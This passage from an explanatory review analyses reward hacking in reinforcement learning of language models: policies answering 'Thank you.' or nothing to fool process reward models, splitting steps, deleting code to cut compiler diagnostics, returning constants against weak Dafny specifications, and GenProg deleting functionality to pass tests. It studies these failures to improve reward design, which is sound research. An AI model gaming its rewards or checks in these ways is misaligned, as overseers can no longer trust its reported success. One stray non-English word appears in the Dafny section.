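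They fixed this by subtracting one baseline from the credit as a whole, so that the number of steps no longer multiplies the baseline. To compute the baseline, they divided by the maximum length of 8,192 tokens rather than by each solution's own length, which could have introduced another length bias.

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports the same failure with Global Step-Reward, a reward from earlier work. In a solution with $K$ steps, each correct step earned $1/K$ and each wrong one $-1/K$. The policy had to put each step between a pair of tags, and it learned to put the entire solution between one pair. Rahman and colleagues explain that a single correct step earns the full 1, while each step of a longer solution earns a fraction. But those fractions also add up to 1 if all the steps are correct.

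Single-step solutions benefit from the baseline. For each step in a solution, training subtracted the average reward of all steps in all 16 solutions to the problem. Suppose all 16 are fully correct, one has a single step and the other 15 have five steps each. The average reward per step is 0.21. Before scaling, the first step's advantage is 0.79 in the one-step solution and −0.05 in each of the others.

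### No steps at all

When Cheng and colleagues relied only on the process reward model, training with minimum-based credit eventually produced replies such as "Thank you." and "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. These replies earned high rewards because the reward model scores each step using only the question and the text so far. "Thank you." contains no mathematical error, and a full solution could still come after it. The reward model has no information about whether more text follows, so it can't penalise the reply for being incomplete.

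Left-to-right reading is probably only part of the explanation. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy on problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, with two process reward models that score each step from the question and the text so far. One of them, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, is designed to find the first mistake, and the reward was the lowest step score. Within 100 training steps, the policy had a reward of 1.0 and an accuracy of 0%, and wrote only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

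The other, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, and the reward was its estimate at the last step. This time the policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. Its reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while its accuracy never got above 4%. An opening sentence contains no mistake but makes no progress either, which may be why it scored well only with the model that checks for mistakes. The two runs also differed in how they combined step scores and in the size of the reward model, so we can't tell from them which difference mattered. The policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, also couldn't have earned much reward by correctly solving problems this hard.

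Tiwari and colleagues also tested how much the reward models rely on the question. Removing the question lowered the Qwen model's score by only 0.07 on average. A reward model that scores a solution almost the same without the question has little basis for penalising an irrelevant reply.

Using the minimum step score favors short replies even more, because adding a step can lower the minimum but never raise it. Suppose each step independently has a 0.95 probability of being correct, and that a correct step scores 0.9 and a wrong one −0.5.

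| Steps | Expected sum | Expected minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 4.15 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 8.30 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 16.60 | 0.00 |

A harmless sentence that always gets 0.9 scores higher than every entry in the last column. Minimum-based credit therefore removes the incentive to add safe steps but creates an incentive to write few steps.

### How long the repair lasted

Minimum-based credit postponed the collapse but did not prevent it. Training of the Qwen2.5-Math models was stable for more than 200 steps, but at step 270 the process reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw such hacking in every experiment that used only the process reward model, and they consider it inevitable with reward models of this design.

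Before the collapse, the best saved version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with process rewards averaged 49.3 on the five tests, compared with 48.3 for a model trained on true answers alone. Training with process rewards also took only about 30% as many steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500.

The researchers then added true answers for about 800 of the 8,000 problems, with an extra reward of 1 for a matching final answer. Training became stable, and the average score rose to 53.3. Answering "Thank you." to one of those 800 problems does not earn the extra reward. The policy cannot distinguish them from the other problems, so it presumably does best by trying to solve them all.

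The evidence for stability is stronger than the evidence for the four-point gain. Most of the gain comes from AMC23, a small set of competition problems on which the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5. The average over the other four tests rose by only 0.6. With the other two base models, the true answers added 2.0 and 3.0 points, and those gains depended much less on AMC23. Cheng and colleagues report scores from each run's best saved version, so the averages leave out the later collapse of the model trained without true answers.

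Checking solutions against true answers did not prevent every failure. When the researchers doubled the process rewards for Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed at step 365, this time towards long outputs. Some very repetitive solutions had begun to pass the answer check, and within five updates repetition became dominant. Withholding reward from solutions that a program identified as repetitive hardly helped, because the policy learned to repeat itself in different words.

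### Many small steps

Rahman and colleagues encountered the opposite of the one-step solution when they rewarded the fraction of correct steps. Their process reward model wrote an explanation and a verdict for each step, then an overall verdict $y$, which was 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. If $k$ of the $n$ steps were correct and the solution had the required format, the reward was

$$R = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

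During training, the policy split easy operations into more and more steps. One problem asked for the sum of all number bases $b > 9$ in which 17 divides 97. The policy's solution had 19 steps at training step 80 and 39 at training step 270. Both solutions reached the correct answer, 70, but the later one used some steps just to make remarks, such as that the notation represents a number in base $b$.

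Adding easy steps to a solution that contains a mistake raises the fraction of steps the checker accepts. One wrong step in 19 gives a fraction of 0.947, and one in 39 gives 0.974. If the checker accepts every step, the fraction is 1 at any length and splitting steps gains nothing. In the example with one mistake, the gain is only 0.011 after multiplying by 0.4. But GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group, so this small difference can still drive the training when all the solutions have the same overall verdict.

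Training with this reward produced the lowest accuracy of the four rewards that Rahman and colleagues compared. Selective Advantage produced the highest, averaging 44.0% on three tests. It trained only on correct steps in solutions that scored at or above the group's average and on wrong steps in solutions that scored below it. Without a penalty on the number of steps, however, it led to even more splitting, because the checker missed many mistakes in long solutions.

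Using only the overall verdict as the reward gave 41.1%, compared with 38% for a reward based on true answers. The number of steps does not directly affect the verdict-based reward, but each solution still had to contain exactly one boxed answer, with nothing after it. Without this rule, the policy learned to add a second, unrelated problem that it could solve. When asked how many minutes a walk would take, it answered 2.5 instead of 204, then correctly multiplied a small matrix by $-\tfrac{1}{2}$, and the reward model gave it full marks.

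Cheng and colleagues had suggested that policies might stop giving empty replies if the reward model wrote out its judgement, as this one does. Rahman and colleagues report no empty replies, but their format rule would have given an empty reply no reward regardless of the reward model's judgement.

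## Code rewarded for producing fewer compiler messages

Tests give little guidance until a program nearly works. Compilers, type checkers and security scanners can give feedback much earlier by reporting diagnostics, which are errors and warnings about particular places in the code, such as the use of an undefined name. The number of diagnostics falls as a programmer fixes the code, but it also falls if the programmer deletes the code.

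### A price on each diagnostic

Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback*, proposes a reward for coding agents, which are language models that edit a project over many steps. After each step, a language server (the program that supplies a code editor with error messages) analyses the workspace, meaning the project's files as they now stand. A formula then gives the workspace a value, called its potential:

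$$\Phi(B_t) = -w_D D_t + w_S S_t + w_A A_t$$

Here $B_t$ is the server's report after step $t$, and $D_t$ is the number of diagnostics in it. $S_t$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far a planned edit has passed its safety checks. $A_t$, also from 0 to 1, is the tool's confidence that it has found the piece of code the agent meant. The reward for a step is the change in potential, minus a penalty if a tool call failed:

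$$r_t = \gamma\,\Phi(B_t) - \Phi(B_{t-1}) - w_E E_t$$

$E_t$ is 1 after a failed call and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Zhang's worked example uses $\gamma = 1$ and weights of 0.5 for diagnostics, 0.4 for safety, 0.1 for confidence and 0.5 for failed calls. In the example, an agent renames a function, which cuts the diagnostics from five to two, raises safety from 0 to 1 and raises confidence from 0.70 to 0.94. The reward for the step is 1.5 + 0.4 + 0.024 = 1.924.

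Zhang proves that, with $\gamma = 1$, a step never earns a negative reward if diagnostics do not increase, safety and confidence do not fall, and no tool call fails. Deleting a faulty function can meet all these conditions. If other code calls the function, deleting it creates new diagnostics, but the agent can remove those by deleting the calls too. The system guards against bad edits by previewing changes by default, confining them to the project folder and, optionally, barring the agent from certain files. None of these safeguards stops a deletion that leaves no new diagnostics, provided the agent may edit the file.

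Zhang intends the reward to supplement a task reward, such as one for passing tests, and bases its form on a theorem about when extra rewards are harmless.

### Why potential-based rewards cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell proved the theorem in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Klassen's lecture slides on their paper, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), illustrate the problem with a bicycle that must reach a goal. Each step loses one point and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds three points for every step towards the goal. A step forward then earns two points and a step back loses one, so the agent gains a point each time it goes forward and back, and it does best by never arriving. Klassen also quotes an account of a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle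 towards its goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point.

Taking three points away for each step back solves the problem, because going forward and back then costs two points overall. Ng and colleagues generalised this idea. Give each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, and reward a move from $s$ to $s'$ with

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

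Adding $F$ to the true reward leaves the best policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer chooses. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the converse, that no other form of reward for single moves, apart from a rescaling of the true reward, guarantees this without further assumptions about the task.

The proof rests on a sum in which most terms cancel. For an episode that passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$, the shaping rewards add up to

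$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \gamma^i \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{i+1}) - \Phi(s_i)\big) = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of every state in between is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The term $\Phi(s_0)$ depends only on the starting state, which the policy cannot change. If the task never ends and $\gamma$ is below 1, the term $\gamma^N \Phi(s_N)$ shrinks to zero as $N$ grows. Shaping then adds the same constant to every policy's total, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

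In a task that ends, the term $\gamma^N \Phi(s_N)$ remains, and the policy can influence the final state $s_N$. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two end states. The first has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, entering the first earns $100 + 10\gamma$ and the second $1000\gamma$, so an agent that maximizes shaped reward will choose the second whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.10.

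Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends, even if the episode only ran out of steps. Cancelling the last shaping reward instead would not work, because the potential of the second-to-last state would remain in the sum. Klassen's summary of the 1999 result already includes a zero potential at the end for tasks without discounting.

### Deleting twelve diagnostics

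Suppose a workspace has 12 diagnostics worth 0.1 each, there is no discounting, and passing the tests earns a task reward of 1. One policy deletes everything, and another tries to repair the code, leaving two diagnostics and a 10% chance of passing the tests. The table leaves out the safety and confidence terms.

| | Deletes everything | Repairs all but two |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping reward, final potential left as it is | 1.2 | 1.0 |
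| Expected task reward | 0 | 0.1 |
| **Total** | **1.2** | **1.1** |
| Shaping reward, final potential set to zero | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Expected task reward | 0 | 0.1 |
| **Total** | **1.2** | **1.3** |

If the final potential stays as it is, deletion earns more unless the repair has at least a 20% chance of passing the tests. A larger penalty per diagnostic raises that threshold. At Zhang's example weight of 0.5, the two remaining diagnostics reduce the repair's reward by 1.0, so even a repair that was certain to pass would only tie with deletion.

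If the final potential is set to zero, the repaired workspace's potential rises from −0.2 to 0 when the episode ends, which adds the missing 0.2 of shaping reward. An agent that changes nothing also receives 1.2 in shaping reward, all of it at the end. The policies then differ only in task reward, as the theorem requires.

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out a drawback of this protection. When the only true reward is for reaching a goal, a zero final potential gives every episode that misses the goal the same total. The paper's method keeps nonzero final potentials, giving up the guarantee in the hope of faster learning. In GRPO, if each output's reward were its total over the episode, shaping would have no effect, because it would add 1.2 to every output in the group and subtracting the group's mean would remove it. Shaping of this kind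 can therefore help only if the training method gives credit to individual steps.

Zhang notes that the reward has the theorem's form if the penalty for failed tool calls is zero, and that a positive penalty may change which policy is best. Because coding episodes end, the guarantee also needs the condition on the final state, but Zhang does not specify a potential for that state. A developer who applied the formula unchanged through the last step would reward deletion, as in the upper half of the table.

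The cancellation can also fail before the end. Zhang's reward counts a change in diagnostics only if both reports cover the same scope, such as the same file, and otherwise sets that part of the reward to zero. An agent could fix three errors in one file for 1.5 points, look at another file, and then put the errors back in the first file without a penalty, because the scope had changed. It could then fix them again for another 1.5 points. The bicycle agent exploited a similar loop by riding in circles. Zhang allows one fixed scope to be used throughout, which would prevent this.

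Both loopholes follow from the formulas. Zhang calculates rewards for two example steps but reports no training run, so there is no evidence on whether an agent trained on this reward would find either loophole.

### Stopping early to avoid penalties

Agents can also gain by stopping early in other kinds of reinforcement learning. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) examines agents that learn by imitating an expert. A classifier called the discriminator estimates the probability $D$ that an action came from the expert rather than the agent, and a formula turns $D$ into a reward for each step. With the formula $\log D$, the reward is always negative, while with $-\log(1-D)$ it is always positive.

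Most such systems give zero reward for everything after an episode ends. The agent therefore gains by ending the episode early if every step has a negative reward, and by prolonging it if every step has a positive one. Another formula, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, can have either sign, but most rewards are negative early in training because the discriminator easily recognises the agent's clumsy actions. Kostrikov and colleagues write that agents trained this way commonly finish early to avoid further penalties instead of learning to imitate the expert.

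Their experiments also show how strong the opposite bias can be. In Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot must keep hopping, they fixed $D$ at 0.5, so every step earned about 0.69 whatever the robot did. The agent still reached about a third of the expert's score without any demonstrations, because staying upright for longer earned more. In a task where a robot arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible, an always-positive reward failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations.

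The researchers corrected both biases by learning a reward for the state after the end of an episode. The discriminator's output can then reflect whether the expert would have stopped at that point. With this change, the agent quickly learned the robot-arm tasks. Grześ's solution also changes the value of the end of an episode, but fixes it at zero, whereas Kostrikov and colleagues learn it from the expert.

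A reward for code would encourage early stopping if, after every step, it penalized each remaining diagnostic. Starting from 12 diagnostics with a penalty of 0.1 each, an agent that fixed one per step for ten steps would lose 0.1 × (11 + 10 + … + 2) = 6.5, while an agent that stopped at once would lose nothing. Zhang's reward avoids this by scoring the change in the count. Its penalty for failed tool calls still applies only to agents that keep working, and at the example weights one failed call cancels the gain from fixing one diagnostic.

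### Credit for running and printing

Sijwali and Saha (2026) trained a model with partial credit in *SecureCodeRL*. The programming problems they used come from competitions, where a program must read input and print the right answer. When they tested three existing models, about 60% of the failed programs printed the wrong output and about 25% printed nothing. Some of the programs that printed nothing had read the input and calculated a result but had no print statement. A reward for passing tests gives such a program zero, the same as text that isn't code.

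Sijwali and Saha therefore gave a functional score of 0.2 to a program that is valid Python, 0.4 if it also runs without crashing, and 0.6 if it prints anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. The total reward is 0.6 times this functional score plus 0.4 times a security score. The security score is 1 if Bandit, a scanner for risky patterns in Python code, finds nothing. The table applies these rules to programs in which Bandit finds nothing.

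| Program | Functional score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempt that crashes | 0.2 | 0.52 |
| Empty file | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| One line that prints 0 and fails every test | 0.6 | 0.76 |
| Full solution that passes every test | 1.0 | 1.00 |

An empty file is valid Python and runs without an error, so it earns more than a serious attempt that crashes, unless the training software rejects empty files. Replacing the crashing attempt with a line that prints 0 raises the reward by 0.24. Replacing that line with a full solution raises it by the same amount but is far harder to learn. The credit for printing gives the model less reason to write programs that print nothing, but any output earns that credit.

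The security score also favours code that does little. Among the three models that Sijwali and Saha tested before training, the one that passed the most tests had the most security findings. DeepSeek-6.7B passed every test on 14.3% of the problems, and 96.3% of its programs had no security findings. For StarCoder2-7B, the figures were 1.3% and 99.7%, and CodeLlama-7B was in between on both measures. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and the difference may simply reflect how much of the code was valid. Only about a fifth of StarCoder2-7B's programs were valid Python, compared with more than four fifths of DeepSeek-6.7B's, and code that does not parse may give the scanner little to find.

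The training results are weak evidence for or against length bias. Sijwali and Saha tested each trained version of a small model on only 20 problems. The best version raised the share of valid programs from 45% to 60% and passed at least one test on a single problem. Two other versions lowered that share to 15% and 25%. Because a crude pattern search flagged more of the best version's code, the researchers suggest that this version wrote longer and more varied programs, but they did not measure length.

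It's also unclear how much the partial credit contributed. If 60% of the programs are valid and Bandit finds nothing in any of them, the formula gives an average reward of at least 0.47, but Sijwali and Saha report 0.41. The lower figure would fit a functional score based only on the share of tests passed.

### Output length under a code-quality score

In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured both accuracy and length. They trained two diffusion language models, which start with blank positions and fill them in over many rounds instead of writing from left to right. One reward was based on the score from Pylint, a program that checks Python code for errors, unused variables and poor style without running it. The score ranges from 0 to 10, and the researchers divided it by 10. Code that did not parse earned nothing.

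The table shows accuracy in percent on three sets of programming problems for one of the models, DiffuCoder. A problem counted as solved only if all three of the model's attempts passed every test.

| Reward | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tests passed | 53.9 | 60.8 | 14.9 |
| Valid syntax | 52.0 | 58.3 | 7.3 |
| Pylint score | 67.1 | 61.7 | 15.5 |

Pylint does not check whether a program does what it is supposed to do, so a policy could have earned a high reward with a tidy program that ignored the problem. This did not happen on a large scale, or more programs would have failed the tests. On the other model, Dream-Coder, the Pylint reward and the test reward gave similar accuracy. However, training made only one pass through the data, used one random seed, and included a KL penalty that kept the policy near its starting point. A longer run might have ended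 differently.

The measured lengths do not show a general drift towards short programs. When Ouyang and colleagues trained on hard problems with rewards that mixed several scores, some policies wrote much longer programs for HumanEval, averaging up to 179.8 tokens, without becoming more accurate. When they trained on easy problems, the mixed reward with the highest accuracy on LiveCodeBench (14.4%) produced programs averaging 121.7 tokens, while other rewards produced averages as high as 190.1. Because the shorter programs were more accurate, their length is no sign of gaming. The mixed rewards included scores other than Pylint's, so these lengths do not isolate Pylint's effect.

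Under the mixed rewards, the total reward rose during training because the policies quickly learned to produce valid code in the right format, but the share of tests passed stayed low. Adding scores for qualities like these to the test reward lowered DiffuCoder's accuracy on LiveCodeBench from 14.9% to between 8.4% and 10.8%, although it raised Dream-Coder's from 3.6% to as much as 11.1%. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that easily satisfied scores can dominate training. This explanation is incomplete, because a score that every output earns in full cancels out in GRPO-style training such as theirs. Scores that still differ between outputs are more likely to have misdirected the policy.

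Pylint's scoring formula may also explain why the programs did not shrink. By default, it divides the number of messages by the number of statements, counting each error five times, and subtracts ten times the result from 10. A program of ten statements with two warnings scores 8. Adding ten harmless statements raises the score to 9, even though both warnings remain. A program of one statement with one style warning scores 0. If Ouyang and colleagues kept this formula, a single message could sharply lower the reward for a very short program.

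Dividing the number of compiler messages by lines of code rewards padding, as averaging over claims did in long factual answers. Any line that is less likely than the average line to cause a message lowers the expected rate, even if it does nothing useful. Using the total number of messages instead removes the reward for padding but restores the reward for deleting code. A program that does not do its job can get a perfect score under either measure, and even a formal verifier, which checks code against a written specification, can accept a trivial program.

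*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, recommends making test results the main reward wherever tests exist, and using other scores only as shaping or for programs that have already passed the tests. If the reward for removing diagnostics applied only to programs that passed, deleting the whole program would normally earn nothing. However, most early attempts at a repair would also earn nothing, which is the problem partial credit was meant to solve.

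## Programs rewarded for passing a formal verifier

A language model trained against a formal verifier has earned full reward with one-line programs wherever the statement to be proved was weak. A verifier should be much harder to game than a test suite, because it proves something about every input instead of checking a few chosen ones, but it guarantees only the statement it proves.

### What a verifier proves

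A formal specification uses machine-checkable logic to describe what a program must do. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, it consists mainly of preconditions, which limit the inputs, and postconditions, which the output must satisfy. Programmers often have to add hints such as loop invariants, which are conditions that stay true on every pass through a loop. Dafny turns the program, its specification and these hints into logical conditions and sends them to an automatic solver. If the solver proves them all, every permitted input leads to an output that satisfies the postconditions.

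Suppose a method should return the largest number in a list of non-negative integers, but its only postcondition is that the result is at least as large as every number in the list. A program that returns the sum of the list satisfies this postcondition. Также requiring the result to occur in the list would rule the program out, but the verifier cannot detect that this requirement is missing. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) therefore distinguishes the given specification, which the verifier checks, from the intended one, which it does not have access to.

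In the extreme case, a program satisfies a specification vacuously because the specification rules out nothing that matters. The postcondition `true` holds for any output. The precondition `false` permits no inputs, so there is nothing to prove. An empty list meets the condition that no number in a list is larger than the next one, because it has no pairs to compare.

### Training on verified code

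For an MIT master's thesis, Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write Dafny programs. The tasks came from APPS, a collection of programming problems that earlier researchers had translated into Dafny. Each task included a description, a specification, sometimes a few helper functions, and a method with an empty body for the policy to fill in. Tan used 618 tasks for training and 265 for validation. The policy wrote eight completions per training task, and a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty compared them.

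A completion earned 1.0 if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it compiled but failed verification, and 0 otherwise. The 0.1 is partial credit, like a reward for fewer compiler messages. To prevent cheating, the reward function compared the preconditions and postconditions with the originals. It also searched for `assume false`, which lets Dafny prove anything that follows, and `{:verify false}`, which turns verification off. A completion that failed these checks earned 0.

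The average validation reward rose from 0.022 before training to 0.581 at step 430. By the last step it had fallen to 0.539, while the training reward had reached 0.752, a sign of overfitting. The thesis's abstract describes the 0.581 as 58.1% "verified reward", but it is a mean that includes partial credit, not the share of programs that Dafny verified. That share must lie between 53.4%, if all the other completions built, and 58.1%, if none of them did. These figures do not show what Dafny proved about the programs.

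### A constant and a borrowed answer

To find out where the reward came from, Tan inspected the completions logged at each validation checkpoint for five validation tasks. The text the policy added quickly got shorter, and for each task the policy was soon adding nearly the same few lines every time.

In a task called Cowbell Packing, the method took two integers and a list and returned an integer. The only postcondition was `result >= 0`. The policy wrote `result := 0;`, which Dafny correctly verified because it satisfies that postcondition.

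Another task asked for the remaining area of a farm. Its specification included a helper function, `RemainingFarmArea(a, b)`, which computed $ab - a - b + 1$. The postconditions required the result to be nonnegative and equal to that function's value, and the policy returned `RemainingFarmArea(a, b)`.

The anti-cheating checks missed both programs because neither changed the specification or switched off any verification. Tan counts a program as a strict success if it passes the verifier with the specification intact and uses no forbidden constructs. The hack rate is the share of verified programs that are not strict successes. Both programs count as strict successes. A model that solved every task with a constant would have a hack rate of zero, because the measure detects tampering with a specification but not weaknesses in it.

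The farm program is better than the cowbell program, whose answer of zero is useless for packing cowbells. The farm program returns the right area for every valid input. It is short because it calls an existing function instead of repeating the formula, which is what a good programmer would do. It fails only as a training exercise, because the policy could earn the reward without working out the formula.

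Tan also describes a drift towards programs that build but fail verification. GRPO's scaling magnifies the small 0.1 reward for building. If one of eight completions earns only that reward and the other seven earn nothing, its advantage is about 2.65, the same as a verified program would get among seven failures.

Five tasks out of 265 are enough to show that these shortcuts exist, but not how much of the 0.581 came from them.

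### Removing the weak tasks

Weak tasks can dominate this kind of training even if they are a minority. A task teaches the policy something only when its completions earn different rewards. Leaving partial credit aside, if each of $K$ completions verifies independently with probability $p$, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

$$1 - p^K - (1-p)^K$$

With eight completions, this probability is 99% for $p = 0.5$ but 8% for $p = 0.01$. An untrained model finds a suitable constant far more often than a verified algorithm, so the tasks that a constant can solve probably supply much of the early training signal. Tan concludes that the choice of tasks is part of the reward.

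To remedy this, Tan widened the pool to all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the Vericoding benchmark, the source of the APPS translations, and then filtered them. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each task from 0 to 3 for difficulty, for how faithfully the specification matched the description, and for how much of the solution it leaked. Tan required a faithfulness of at least 2 and a difficulty of at least 1, and allowed mild leakage. This left 1,149 tasks, including only 196 of the 677 APPS tasks. Not all of the excluded APPS tasks had faulty specifications, because the filter also removed some for being too easy.

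| Average validation reward | Before training | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 0.022 | 0.581 | 0.539 |
| Filtered tasks | 0.003 | 0.247 | 0.097 |

Tan interprets the lower rewards as a more accurate signal. That is plausible, but along with the filter change, the policy now had to return its code in JSON, a structured format, which gave it a new way to fail.

Overfitting does not explain the fall from 0.247 to 0.097, because it would have raised the training reward, which also fell, from 0.197 to 0.090. A policy whose programs always built but never verified would score exactly 0.1, so the final model may have earned almost all its reward from partial credit. The averages are also consistent with a model that produced verified programs nearly one time in ten and programs that failed to build the rest of the time.

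### Four attempts with feedback

Tan next let the policy try each task up to four times, and showed it Dafny's error messages after each failure. A success on attempt $t$ earned $0.75^{t-1}$, and tampering with the specification carried a penalty of 0.5. Training raised the share of held-out tasks that a 30-billion-parameter model solved within four attempts from 5.4% to 31.1%. This is a fairer comparison than the one in the thesis's summary, which reports an improvement from 9.7% to 31.1%. The 9.7% is the seven-billion-parameter model's final average reward after one attempt, including partial credit. Tan acknowledges that the summary's comparison mixes several changes.

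Outputs got shorter here too, from about 220 tokens per attempt to between 125 and 130, while the share of attempts that passed the verifier rose from 1–2% to about 10%. The higher pass rate reflected real progress on tasks that Tan had screened for weak specifications, although shrinking outputs are often a warning sign.

Some of the shortening was less desirable. In the training logs, 558 attempts at a task began with a failure, and in 52.5% of these the policy later replied with almost nothing. In one of these attempts, the first program contained a nontrivial loop whose invariant Dafny could not prove. The second reply was an empty method body, and the third and fourth contained no code.

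The reward did not favour these replies. The empty body built but failed verification, so it earned the same 0.1 as the loop, and the replies without code earned 0. The penalty on long outputs cannot explain them either, because it began only at 5,120 tokens. The more likely problem is that keeping a nearly correct program earned no extra reward. Each retry also included only the policy's latest attempt, so once the policy had deleted the loop, the loop was no longer in its input. The policy rarely learned from the error messages. Of 90 logged validation runs that ended in success, 87 had succeeded on the first attempt.

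### When the model writes the specification

A model that writes its own specifications can pass the verifier even more easily than one that submits an empty program against a weak specification. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write specifications for existing Dafny programs. The verifier checks that the program satisfies the new specification, but every program satisfies `ensures true`, the Dafny form of an empty postcondition.

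Their reward therefore includes a measure of how much a specification rules out. Before training, the researchers ran each program on sample inputs and had a language model propose wrong outputs for those inputs. A good specification should reject these wrong input-output pairs. A candidate earns 0.05 if the software can extract its code, 0.15 more if it compiles, 0.30 more if it verifies, and then up to 0.50 more depending on the share of wrong pairs its specification rejects. The table applies these rules to a program that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. There are four wrong pairs, one of which has an empty list as the input and 99 as the output.

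| Specification | Verifies | Wrong pairs rejected | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ensures true` | yes | 0 | 0.50 |
| A serious attempt that Dafny cannot prove | no | not tested | 0.20 |
| For non-empty lists, the result is at least as large as every element | yes | 1 | 0.625 |
| For every list, the result is at least as large as every element; for non-empty lists, it is also one of them | yes | 3 | 0.875 |

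The empty specification scores 0.30 higher than the serious attempt. A policy that cannot yet write provable specifications would score highest by writing empty ones, and might take many updates to rediscover anything better. Huang and colleagues therefore give a reward of 0 to trivial specifications such as `ensures true` and `requires false`. This removes the most obvious shortcut, but probably not similar ones. For example, the postcondition that the result is at least −1 is not literally trivial, but it rejects none of the four wrong pairs and would presumably still earn 0.50.

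The rest depends on the wrong pairs, which appear to help. On a set of programs not used in training, the specifications from the seven-billion-parameter model rejected 24.3% of wrong pairs, up from 18.2% before reinforcement learning. The share that verified on a single try nearly doubled, to 10.4%. In a smaller model, leaving the wrong pairs out of the reward lowered the rejection rate from 22.2% to 19.1%. Leaving out the reward for verification raised the rejection rate to 29.4%, but the model then wrote demanding specifications that Dafny could prove less often than before training. Huang and colleagues did not test the penalty for trivial specifications separately, so it is unknown how often a policy would have exploited the loophole.

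One example shows that a weak specification and a strong one can differ by only a few words. A method reports whether a list contains an item with a given name. The dataset's reference specification requires that if the method returns true, such an item exists. It requires nothing when the method returns false, so a program that always returns false satisfies it. Changing "if" to "if and only if" rules out that program. The reference specification rejected two of the eight wrong pairs for this method, while the two-way version that the trained model found rejected all eight.

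### The program that sorted nothing

Automatic programming tools exploited weak requirements long before language models wrote code. GenProg, a program repair tool from 2009, makes random edits to a faulty program, keeps the variants that pass the most tests, and repeats. *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013), a conference talk by one of GenProg's creators, describes MIT Lincoln Laboratory's trial of the tool on a sorting program. The tests checked that the output was in sorted order, and GenProg passed them with a program that always output nothing. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of such anecdotes, describes the same case as a program that always returned an empty list.

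Weimer also recalls an early trial on a web server with a security hole in the code that handled POST requests, which browsers use to submit data. Five tests covered other functions, such as fetching a page, and one more check passed only if the attack failed. GenProg removed POST handling. It produced a good repair once it had a sixth test. Weimer advises anyone who writes tests for a repair tool to ask whether an empty program can pass them.

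GenProg's developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 bugs, counting any patch that passed the tests. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness of Generate-And-Validate Patch Generation System*, found that most of the patches they examined amounted to a single deletion of functionality. According to *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018), they argued that GenProg had correctly repaired only 2 of the 105 bugs. The counts differ partly because the scripts that ran the tests had errors, and partly because the lower count includes only correct patches.

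A deletion can still be the right repair. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen, Weimer and colleagues (2025) recall a patch that closed a security hole in a web server by disabling single-character replacements in text. When they replayed past requests, the share of responses that changed was not statistically different from zero. They consider such a patch acceptable when the hole is severe and no engineer is available. The tests alone could not have distinguished this patch from the removal of POST handling, because the difference depends on which functions people use.

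### Whether shortness itself earned the reward

In the medical answers, deleting doubtful claims could raise the score of an otherwise identical answer. The verifier's reward has no term that favors such deletions. On the cowbell task, `result := 0` earned 1.0, but the postcondition would have given the same reward to `result := 7`, a correct packing algorithm, or a hundred lines of pointless arithmetic whose result was a square, provided that Dafny could verify them. The policy settled on a program that was easy to write. GenProg's tricks were not all short either. When its developers limited processor time, some of its programs slept forever, because a sleeping program uses no processor time.

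Length matters indirectly, because a verifier accepts a program only if every proof succeeds, and longer programs usually need more proofs. A loop, for example, needs invariants that the solver can establish. A policy whose full algorithm verifies three times in ten will earn more by returning a constant that always verifies, but only if the specification allows it. If the postcondition described the correct packing, the constant would fail verification and earn only the 0.1 for building.

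The sorting test comes closer to a true length bias. A program that returns $n$ different numbers in random order passes with probability $1/n!$, which is one half for two numbers and 1 in 120 for five, while an empty list always passes. A broken sorting program can therefore raise its score by returning a shorter list. But the test would also accept a million zeros. Also requiring the output to contain the same numbers as the input would rule out both the empty list and the zeros.

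A minimum length would therefore be the wrong fix for these rewards. The policy could pad its constant with harmless statements to reach the minimum, and the one-line farm program would lose its reward even though it is correct.

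## Models that stop explaining when only the final answer is rewarded

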